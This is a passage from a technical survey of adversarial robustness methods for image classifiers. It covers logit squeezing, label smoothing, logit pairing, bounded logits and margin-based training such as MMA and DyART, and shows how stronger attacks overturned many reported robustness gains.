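Another flaw in the CIFAR-100 comparison is that the cross-entropy network seems to have been poorly trained, which makes it a doubtful baseline for the gains under attack. Li and colleagues write that their loss keeps accuracy on unmodified images comparable, but the cross-entropy network scored 40.2% and the one trained with their loss scored 67.7%. Chen and colleagues had reached 68.1% with cross-entropy, on a different architecture.

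The last argument is that larger budgets made attacks more successful, with a success rate close to 100% at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy falls with every budget increase in the table above, but for MIM a fivefold increase lowers it by less than two points. At 0.3, the success rate was close to 100% only on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where PGD left 4.6% accuracy. PGD left 39.7% on MNIST and 33.2% on KMNIST.

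The results of Carlini and Wagner's attack are further evidence that the testing was weak. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so accuracy should reach zero if the search succeeds. After 100 steps, accuracy with the new loss was still 30.2% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on MNIST, and accuracy with cross-entropy was 42.2% on MNIST. Li and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps on MNIST, as Chen and colleagues had done, and accuracy fell to 30.1% with the new loss and 0.0% with cross-entropy. This shows that 100 steps were too few, and the remaining 30.1% suggests that 1,000 were also too few.

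The small step size probably added to the problem. The attack usually uses the Adam optimiser, whose steps are roughly as long as the learning rate, here 0.001. The attack also adjusts each pixel indirectly, through a function that keeps the pixel's value between 0 and 1 and changes it by at most half the step size. A hundred steps could then change a pixel's value by only about 0.05, and by much less if the pixel was nearly black or white, as most MNIST pixels are.

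### Outside tests

Li and colleagues appear to have published the only test of guided complement entropy by another group, which they ran for comparison. On CIFAR-100, it kept more accuracy than cross-entropy under every attack, although the weak baseline makes the size of the gain uncertain. On Tiny ImageNet, it barely helped. Accuracy under PGD at 0.015 was 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for cross-entropy, and accuracy on unmodified images was 32.8%, compared with 38.2%. Chen and colleagues had reported 9.52% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at the much larger budget of 0.04, but with a different network whose accuracy on unmodified images was 61.4%.

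No other group seems to have published a re-test of the probabilistically compact loss, and neither loss appears to have a published AutoAttack result. A re-test would be fairly easy, since the code for both losses is public. Targeted PGD on the logit margin, trying each wrong class in turn, would be a sensible start. Until then, the best available upper bounds on robust accuracy for the probabilistically compact loss come from the most successful attacks in the original paper: 27.6% for VGG-13 and 10.2% for the residual network on CIFAR-10 at 0.04, and 22.1% on CIFAR-100 at 0.015.

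## Keeping the logits small

Li and colleagues' logit constraint was one of several attempts to make networks robust by keeping their logits small. In 2018, a penalty on the logits raised accuracy under attack in an experiment that included it only as a control. Researchers also noticed that adversarially trained networks have smaller logits than ordinary ones. These observations suggested that a loss that shrank the logits directly might also make a network robust, without the computation needed to attack it throughout training.

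Small logits may be an effect of training on attacked images rather than a cause of robustness, so shrinking another network's logits would not necessarily make it robust. Later attacks suggest that shrinking logits mostly failed to make networks robust.

### Why adversarial training shrinks the logits

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated how large a change an attacker needs to turn the true class t into a wrong class i:

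(zₜ − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzᵢ‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of the gap. The formula is therefore the earlier ratio of logit margin to slope, with the slope measured at the image itself. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of test images would withstand a one-step attack at 8/255, and 56.2% withstood FGSM. It was much less accurate on MNIST, where the larger budget gives the network more room to depart from a straight line.

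On both datasets, adversarial training increased this ratio even though it shrank the gap between the logits, because it shrank the slope far more. For example, if the gap falls from 2 to 1 while the slope falls from 100 to 20, the distance to the boundary grows from 0.02 to 0.05.

Shafahi and colleagues also explain why the gap shrinks. A network under attack gets some of its training images wrong, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the loss is lowest when the network is less certain. On this account, small logits are a by-product of training on hard images. Small logits alone would bring the decision boundary closer to the images.

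Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless suspected that gap and slope were linked, since adversarial training seemed unable to reduce one without the other. They asked whether shrinking the logits directly would also reduce the slope. Dividing every logit by ten would leave the decision boundary where it was, so a penalty on the logits helps only if training reduces the slope by a larger factor than the gap.

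### Squeezing and pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three penalties. The simplest is logit squeezing, which adds the squared length of the logit vector to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · ‖z‖²

Cross-entropy alone always rewards larger logits, but with the penalty, the optimal size is finite. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, derive this size for a network that can set each image's logits freely. The true class's optimal logit is (1 − pₜ)/λ, and each wrong class's is −pᵢ/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the logit margin is about 3.8 and the true class's probability is 0.83. With λ = 0.5, the margin falls to about 1.5 and the probability to 0.33.

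An ordinary network could nearly reach such an optimum just by scaling down its logits, which would prevent saturation but would not remove any adversarial examples.

Clean logit pairing takes two random training images, x and x′, and penalises the difference between their logits:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Kannan and colleagues included clean pairing as a control, to separate the effect of pairing from the effect of the adversarial examples in their main method. To their surprise it worked well, even though the two images usually belong to different classes and the penalty may pull the logits of a cat image towards those of a truck image. They guessed that it was making the logits smaller, which led them to try squeezing. Their guess fits the algebra, because the average squared distance between the logit vectors of two independent random images is twice the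 variance of the logits. Clean pairing therefore squeezes the logits towards their average instead of towards zero.

In adversarial logit pairing, the main method, the second image is an attacked version x̃ of the first:

loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖²

The formula is nearly the same, but the difference between z(x) and z(x̃) measures how far the logits move when an attacker uses the perturbation budget. A loss computed only on clean images cannot measure this. Adversarial pairing requires an attack at every training step, so it takes no less computation than adversarial training.

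The first results looked excellent. Under 40 steps of PGD on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN at 12/255, clean pairing kept 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. Logit squeezing and clean pairing, which need little computation, both also added Gaussian noise to the training images. On ImageNet at 16/255, adversarial pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% under targeted attacks of up to ten steps. Kannan and colleagues hoped that clean pairing would lead to defences that were "essentially free".

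### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is older, and its original purpose was to reduce overfitting, not to stop attacks. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. With smoothing of strength α and k classes, the target is 1 − α + α/k for the true class and α/k for each of the others.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the resulting loss in terms of the gaps Mᵢ = zₜ − zᵢ:

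loss = log( 1 + Σᵢ≠ₜ exp(−Mᵢ) ) + (α/k) · Σᵢ≠ₜ Mᵢ

The logarithm is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps widen. The added sum rises with them. The two balance when every wrong class has probability α/k, which makes all the gaps equal:

M = log( (k − (k − 1)α) / α )

For ten classes, the best gap is 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. The logits in Fu and colleagues' networks shrank accordingly, from a range of about −5 to 15 without smoothing to a range of −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. However, smoothing controls only the gaps. As Kannan and colleagues point out, it does not prevent very large logits if the probabilities stay the same, for instance when a constant is added to every logit.

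*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) treats label smoothing as one of a broad class of penalties that make training cluster the logits around finite targets instead of maximising the margin. Label smoothing therefore resembles the losses that cluster features around a centre, and it shares their weakness of setting a target at each training image without limiting how quickly the logits change nearby.

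### A bounded function before softmax

Kanai and colleagues build the limit on the logits into the network instead of the loss. The obvious way to do this is to pass each of the last layer's outputs through the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by a constant γ. No logit can then exceed γ.

Bounding the logits with tanh fails because tanh approaches its limits without reaching them. Cross-entropy can always fall a little further if the inputs to tanh move further from zero. Kanai and colleagues call these inputs pre-logits, and they grow while the logits stay small. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, networks with small logits were still vulnerable if their pre-logits were large.

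Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a function that reaches its maximum at a finite point:

g(z) = 2 · ( zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)² ) − 1, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

It resembles tanh, but it peaks at about 1.2 when z is about 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. Its minimum is about −1.2, when z is about −2.4. Pushing a pre-logit past these points brings no benefit in training, and the measured pre-logits did settle near 2.4. With γ = 1 and ten classes, the largest possible logit margin is 2.4, which gives the true class a probability of 0.55. γ has to stay fixed, because when Kanai and colleagues let it change during training, the logits grew again and the benefit disappeared.

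Kanai and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to argue that robustness requires finite logits. The ideal logits under cross-entropy are infinite, and a function that jumps between infinities has no finite slope. The argument is correct, but every real network stops training with finite logits, so the requirement excludes very little. Bounding the logits doesn't bound the slope either, since an output confined between −1.2 and 1.2 can still cross that whole range when the pixels change by 0.001. Kanai and colleagues themselves call it an open question why small logits should improve robustness.

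### Adding Gaussian noise

Shafahi and colleagues made the strongest claim for these methods. They argued that logit squeezing or label smoothing could replace adversarial training when combined with Gaussian noise on the training images.

The noise was essential. On MNIST, a network trained with label smoothing alone classified 99.4% of unmodified images correctly but none under a 40-step PGD attack. Noise alone gave about 11% accuracy under attack, and the two together gave 76.8%. Stronger smoothing and five times as many training steps as usual raised this to 83.6%, still well short of the 93.2% for adversarial training.

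On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with added noise seemed to outperform adversarial training. A wide network trained with strong squeezing and noise of standard deviation 20/255 had 92.7% clean accuracy and 52.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.3% and 45.8%, and its training used about four times as many gradient computations.

Shafahi and colleagues explain that a penalty on clean images constrains the network only at those images, and that noise extends the constraint to points around them. In their measurements on MNIST, the slope falls sharply when they combine noise with either method. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, and random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, as they did for the linear classifier in the first section.

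Shafahi and colleagues tried stronger attacks on a similar network with slightly more noise. With PGD on the logit margin, accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. Nine random restarts of a 20-step attack on cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%. They concluded that the attacks were working and that the gradients weren't masked. But they varied the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, and an attack may need many of both if the loss surface is rough.

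Their tables also contain a clear anomaly. One label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network kept 33.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but only 2.0% under FGSM and about 10% under attacks transferred from another network. A properly working PGD attack can't do worse than either. (The 10% is exactly what guessing would give, and it barely varies between six different attacks, so the cause may be a faulty test rather than masked gradients.)

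### More steps, larger steps and many restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own networks with squeezing and clean pairing, including the Gaussian noise, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the best setting from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed.

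On MNIST the budget was 0.3. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the tuned attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, each a third of the permitted range. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet the budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. The default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255. The last column shows results for the tuned attack repeated 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other sets. All figures are percentages of 1,000 test images.

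| Network | Clean | Default PGD | Tuned, one run | Tuned, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean pairing | 48.5 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

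For about a third of the MNIST images, the squeezed network withstood one run of the tuned attack but not all 10,000 runs. Plots of the loss around individual images show that squeezing and pairing had created many local maxima, which is why only a few starting points led to an adversarial example for some images.

SPSA, the attack that estimates gradients from queries, does not reveal the problem either. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, because it also climbs the loss from one starting point and gets stuck when the loss surface is rough. Default PGD also left accuracy above 50%.

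These results don't strictly refute Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, because the new tests used smaller networks, weaker squeezing and twice the budget. But their wide, heavily squeezed network hasn't been tested in a comparable way, with large steps and many restarts, so its 40.9% is best read as a loose upper bound.

### Does adversarial pairing add anything?

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network trained with logit pairing that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the original perturbation budget of 16/255 and targeted random wrong classes. The supplied evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps. Raising that to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and a standard PGD attack of up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. That attack made the network predict the target class in 98.6%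 of cases. When the attack could cause any wrong prediction, accuracy was 0.1%.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other networks, which they hadn't released. The released network was also trained to classify only clean images, and used attacked images only in the pairing term. The paper mainly recommends adding pairing to adversarial training. So the 0.6% shows that this network was not robust and that ten or twenty attack steps were far too few to reveal this, but it doesn't show what pairing adds to adversarial training.

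Mosbach and colleagues tested that directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent under their strongest attack, without and with the pairing term.

| Images used for cross-entropy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.0 → 88.9 | 0.0 → 10.7 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 88.2 → 89.9 | 7.3 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 13.5 |
| Attacked only | 88.0 → 85.7 | 6.7 → 6.4 | 16.3 → 16.5 |

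On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pairing the logits of each clean image with those of its attacked version did about as well as adversarial training, even when the cross-entropy term used only clean images. The benefit came from the attacked image in the pair, since clean pairing uses almost the same formula but ended with accuracy under attack near zero. On Tiny ImageNet, however, pairing without adversarial training failed. The training attacks there targeted each image's least likely class, which may have made them too weak to learn from.

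When half the training images were adversarial, logit pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points. When all of them were, it produced no reliable gain, since the 0.2-point increase on Tiny ImageNet amounts to two images out of 1,000. Mosbach and colleagues are also unsure whether the remaining gains reflect real robustness or just a rougher loss surface.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked how much of the gain comes from pairing at all. Expanding the square gives

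‖z − z̃‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z̃‖² − 2 z · z̃

where z̃ stands for the logits of the attacked image. Two of the three terms are simply logit squeezing, and only the product z · z̃ compares the two images. On CIFAR-10, adding pairing to adversarial training cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Summers and Dinneen then replaced pairing with plain squeezing and recovered slightly more than half of its improvement under ten steps of PGD. Adding squeezing on top of pairing made the network less robust at every strength they tried.

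The improvement was small. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD was 45.2% with adversarial training alone and 48.3% with pairing added. Under SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images, the figures were 45.4% and 46.1%. Most of the gain disappeared under SPSA, which doesn't use exact gradients, and Summers and Dinneen accept that pairing probably masks gradients to some degree. They also tried weighting the squeezing and pairing terms separately and adding label smoothing and blended training images. That combination reached 51.1% under PGD and 47.9% under SPSA, but clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.5%.

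*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also finds that adversarial pairing raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. It suggests that forcing the two sets of logits to be equal is too strict, and proposes a term that compares their relative sizes instead.

### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Label smoothing produced some of the most misleading figures of any defence. Fu and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on clean images with α = 0.9 and attacked it at 8/255. The table compares it with a network they trained adversarially using Mądry and colleagues' method.

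| Attack | Label smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD on the logit margin, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| Logit margin against each wrong class, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Logit margin, varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.13 |
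| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Judged by 20-step PGD, the smoothed network was more accurate under attack than almost any defence before or since. Two of the usual warning signs were present, though, since one-step FGSM and the transferred attack both did better than PGD. (Fu and colleagues label the Auto-PGD column "AA", but it is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.)

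Saturation can't be the explanation, because the network's logits were tiny and replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin changed the result by less than a point. Where the attack started mattered much more. The most successful attack first moves the image to push the logits in a random direction, then lowers the margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack, in Euclidean distance, was also sensitive to the starting image. It left 37.8% accuracy when the search started from the original image and 8.5% when it started from a black one.

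Fu and colleagues conclude that smoothing traps gradient attacks at local optima, but say they don't know why. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) propose a different mechanism, the imbalanced gradients described earlier, and counter it by attacking the margin's two logits separately before combining them. Fu and colleagues discuss imbalanced gradients as a possible effect of label smoothing, but doubt that they are the full explanation.

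Summers and Dinneen saw the same collapse with a smaller network. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy with label smoothing was 41.7% under 10 steps of PGD, 34.4% under 20 and 7.2% under 1,000. In this case a gradient-free attack, SPSA, also exposed the weakness, reducing accuracy to 8.9%. On CIFAR-100, only 10 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0.9%.

The two groups disagree about whether smoothing protects against attackers who can't see inside the network. Summers and Dinneen found that a smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy under attacks transferred from an ordinary one, and they recommend smoothing as a black-box defence. Fu and colleagues measured 8.15% accuracy under the same kind of attack. The networks and the strength of smoothing differed, but a defence whose effect varies this much with such choices isn't reliable.

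Smoothing can also make an adversarially trained network look more robust than it is. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step FGSM examples, each starting from a large random change to the image. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. When they increased only the smoothing, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. Training with ten attack steps instead of one greatly reduced this false gain. They argue that several published defences owed much of their apparent robustness to heavy smoothing, and that such defences can pass the standard checks for gradient masking.

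### Targeted attacks on squeezing, smoothing and the bounded function

Kanai and colleagues responded to the earlier re-tests with attacks that don't use gradients. Under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary 18-layer network had 0.3% accuracy, while networks with small logits had 20% to 32%. Square Attack uses random search, which gradient masking doesn't affect, so they concluded that limiting the logits does more than hide the gradient.

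In an appendix to the same paper, Kanai and colleagues used much stronger attacks. They ran Auto-PGD with five restarts, once on cross-entropy and once on the targeted DLR loss. These are two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. None of these four networks had adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
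| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A wider network also had zero accuracy in every case under the targeted attack. The full AutoAttack could hardly have left any of these networks with higher accuracy. The Square Attack results therefore measure how hard it is to attack these networks by random search, not how many adversarial examples exist. That difficulty may matter when an attacker can only query the network.

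Beyond its peak, the bounded function slopes the other way, so the gradient there points in the wrong direction and could have misled attacks. Kanai and colleagues checked this by replacing the function with tanh while computing the attack and then restoring the original. The substitution helped PGD only at budgets above 10/255, so the reversed slope was not what had protected the network from PGD at 8/255. It also clearly did not hinder the targeted attack.

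They also measured how much each convolutional layer can amplify a change to its input. The theory calls for a reduction in slope, and the bounded function lowered the average from 19.6 to 11.2. An ordinary network with adversarial training averaged 17.1, yet it kept 46.1% accuracy under the targeted attack that reduced the bounded network to zero. Multiplying the layers' slopes gives only a loose upper limit on the slope of the whole network, and here that limit is lower for the less robust network.

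MNIST is the only dataset on which the three methods still showed a benefit. At a budget of 0.15, half the usual one, a network with four convolutional layers had 27.7% accuracy under the targeted attack after ordinary training, 38% to 40% with the three methods, and 98.1% with adversarial training. The attack used five restarts and may well have missed some adversarial examples, since in the earlier MNIST re-test, at twice this budget, 10,000 restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%.

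Keeping the logits small during adversarial training does little harm and may help slightly. In Kanai and colleagues' tests with the targeted attack, the 18-layer network's accuracy was 46.1% with adversarial training alone, 47.4% with squeezing, 47.6% with smoothing and 46.2% with the bounded function. On the wider network, no method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. They trained each network only once per setting, so differences of this size may be due to chance. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared several strengths of label smoothing in adversarial training and, according to Naseer and colleagues, found that moderate smoothing helps but excessive smoothing hurts. *Soften to Defend* (2024) adapts the smoothed labels during adversarial training and reports 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

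*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) is a more recent attempt to do without adversarial training. It penalises the variance of each image's logits, both for the original image and for a masked copy. It reports 87.64% clean accuracy and, under Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, robustness close to the 42.27% of an adversarially trained network. Adding the logit penalty and a term for consistency between views lowered accuracy somewhat under PGD and cross-entropy attacks but raised it substantially under DLR. DLR is a better test than most of these methods faced at first, because it ignores the scale of the logits. However, a rough loss surface can still hinder attacks that use DLR, and targeted attacks with many large-step restarts defeated the earlier networks with small logits.

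## Enlarging the distance from an input to the decision boundary

The losses in the last three sections change a network's features, probabilities or logits and are meant to enlarge the input margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. The methods in this section put that distance directly into the loss. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network of useful size, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it and where in the image space they apply the correction.

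### A straight-line estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, begin with the loss they would ideally use. Let d be the distance from an image to the boundary between its true class t and a wrong class i, and let γ be the distance they want. A correctly classified image gets a penalty of γ − d, or zero if d is at least γ. A misclassified image gets a penalty of γ + d, because it has to move d to reach the boundary and another γ beyond it.

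To estimate d, they treat the logits as straight lines around the image. If g = zₜ − zᵢ is the gap between the two logits, then a small change δ gives

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δ · ∇ₓg(x)

The boundary is where the right-hand side reaches zero. Its estimated distance is the familiar ratio of gap to slope, |g| / ‖∇ₓg‖, with the slope taken at the image. For an L∞ attacker ‖∇ₓg‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and for an L2 attacker it is the gradient's ordinary length. The loss for one wrong class becomes

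max( 0, γ − (zₜ − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzᵢ‖ )

The formula also covers misclassified images, since their gap is negative. Elsayed and colleagues take the sum or the maximum over the wrong classes. They also apply the formula at hidden layers, using the features there instead of the pixels.

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but it can be wrong for a deep network because it uses the slope at a single point, and the slope can change within the perturbation budget. If g = 2 at the cat photograph and the slope there is 10, the estimated distance is 0.2, over six times the budget of 8/255. But if the slope rises to 100 once the pixels have changed by 0.005, the remaining gap of 1.95 closes after a further change of 0.0195. The boundary is then only 0.0245 away, which is inside the budget.

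Differentiating the ratio exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. They found that this made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, but it makes the problem worse. The update is then the gradient of the logit gap divided by the slope, so it does not reward a smaller slope. It even favours multiplying all the logits by ten, which does not change the estimated distance.

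The target distances were also odd. On CIFAR-10, γ was at least 5,000, although two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel value on the usual scale. With an L∞ distance at the input layer, the penalty could therefore reach zero only where the estimated distance was very inaccurate.

Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, far less than the extra time adversarial training needs. Elsayed and colleagues tested the networks with FGSM and its many-step version. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under FGSM was 44% with the new loss and 33% with cross-entropy. The attack was probably weak, since a network trained with cross-entropy still had 33% accuracy at such a large budget, so these results provide little information about the input margin. A much later re-test, described below, found essentially no robustness.

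### Training at the nearest adversarial example

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that methods like this fail because the slope at the image poorly predicts where the boundary is. Their alternative, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), searches for the boundary and then trains there.

For each correctly classified image, let δ* be the shortest change that makes the network wrong. Its length d is the input margin. MMA aims to minimise

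Σ over correct images of max( 0, d_max − d ) + β · Σ over misclassified images of the cross-entropy

so it enlarges each margin until it reaches d_max, and treats misclassified images in the ordinary way.

The distance d is found by a search, so it is hard to differentiate. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the classification loss at x + δ* increases the margin, so there is no need to differentiate the search. The true class and its rival are tied at x + δ*. If a small update to the weights gives the true class a slight lead there, that point is no longer an adversarial example, and the nearest one must be farther away. For smooth losses and norms, they also prove that the gradient of the margin is the negative gradient of this loss times a positive factor.

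The plain logit margin made training unstable because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class comes to have the largest logit. Ding and colleagues replace the largest wrong logit with a smooth version, log Σᵢ≠ₜ exp(zᵢ), which is never smaller. The boundary this defines is slightly closer to the image than the real one, so pushing it outwards increases a lower bound on the margin. On this smooth boundary, the true class has probability one half. MMA uses cross-entropy because it can't saturate there and its gradient points in the same direction as that of the smooth margin.

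A training step has three parts:

- PGD attacks each correctly classified image, using the length that the search found for that image last time.
- A binary search along the line from the image through the attacked version finds where the prediction changes.
- If that point is closer than d_max, it joins the batch as a training example.

A third of the loss still comes from clean images. Without that part, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the decision boundary during training.

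MMA is thus a form of adversarial training with a separate budget for every image. Ding and colleagues use it to point out a weakness in ordinary adversarial training. If the boundary is 0.010 from an image and the training budget is 0.031, adversarial training reduces the loss at a distance of 0.031, well past the boundary, where the network is already wrong. That loss can fall while the boundary stays at 0.010 or even moves in to 0.008. Reducing the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the margin only when the budget is no larger than the margin.

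They found signs of this in L2 training on CIFAR-10. Among 500 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after adversarial training with a fixed budget, against 20.4% after MMA. In L∞ at 24/255, fixed-budget training also produced a network that did no better than guessing. Growing the budget from zero over the first 50 epochs raised clean accuracy to 58.4%.

The main CIFAR-10 results are below, as percentages. An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, ten generated against the network itself and the rest transferred from other networks.

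| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Adversarial, budget 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

MMA's advantage at 8/255 was less than one percentage point. It did better at 16/255, without the heavy loss of clean accuracy that came from training at that budget. TRADES, the established variant of adversarial training, was well ahead of MMA at 8/255.

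The small advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% accuracy at 8/255 for Ding and colleagues' network, instead of the reported 47.18%. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% and was also more accurate on clean images. The original tests were reasonably careful. Besides the 320 attacks, Ding and colleagues ran SPSA on 100 images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed. But their tests seem to have lacked an attack aimed at each wrong class in turn. Accuracy was 50.26% under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 41.74% with the targeted version.

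In the L2 norm at 0.5, MMA's reported robust accuracy of 66.18% fell only slightly, to 66.09%, which suggests the original measurement was sound. The other four L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the same evaluation all scored higher, between 66.44% and 72.91%, but the networks differ in architecture and training data, so a close ranking would be unwise.

### Controlling how the boundary moves

A weight update that pushes the boundary away from one image can pull it towards another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which that image's input margin grows during training. If x̂ is the nearest boundary point and g the logit margin, then

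speed = (rate at which training raises g at x̂) / (slope of g at x̂)

Dividing by the slope makes sense because the same increase in g moves the boundary less where g is steeper. Raising g by 0.1 at the boundary moves the boundary back by about 0.001 where the slope is 100 and by about 0.005 where it is 20.

Xu and colleagues took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD, and applied a single step of adversarial training to each. Even within the batch used for the update, the decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network, and to 29.4% in the second.

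Their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), adds a cost to the clean cross-entropy for each correctly classified image with input margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R is below r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cost falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest when the margin is small, so an update that lowers the total cost will tend to favour the images closest to the boundary, even at some expense to those farther away. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, this preference is slight because the exponential is nearly a straight line. If distances are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, as r₀ implies, an image at the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one 16/255 away. The cut-off at r₀ and the division by slope probably matter more than the exponential.

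The gradient of this cost with respect to the network's weights θ is

h′(R) · ∇θ g(x̂) / (slope of g at x̂)

MMA leaves out the slope. Elsayed and colleagues' shortcut includes it, and their update looks almost the same as Xu and colleagues', but it is evaluated at the image instead of the boundary. The location makes a large difference because differentiating g / slope gives one term for the change in g and another for the change in slope, and the second is multiplied by g. On the boundary g is zero, so ignoring the second term has no effect. At the image g is not zero, and the shortcut omits the only term that would have flattened the network.

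DyART uses FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, to find x̂. The exact search must consider every wrong class at every step, so Xu and colleagues also use a smooth approximation of the decision boundary, with a parameter that keeps it closer to the true boundary than MMA's approximation. The search takes 20 steps per update, which makes DyART slower than ordinary adversarial training with seven or ten steps.

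All the following figures are percentage accuracies under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues trained the networks themselves on CIFAR-10, using the same wide architecture for each.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

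DyART beats adversarial training by 1.5 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 without losing clean accuracy, and by about the same margin on Tiny ImageNet (18.02% against 16.46%). It beats TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255, but has better clean accuracy. With extra training images from a generative model, it reached 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. These gains are modest but look real. MMA, which uses nearly the same approach, is nine points behind ordinary adversarial training in the same table, so training to enlarge the input margin does not guarantee a larger margin.

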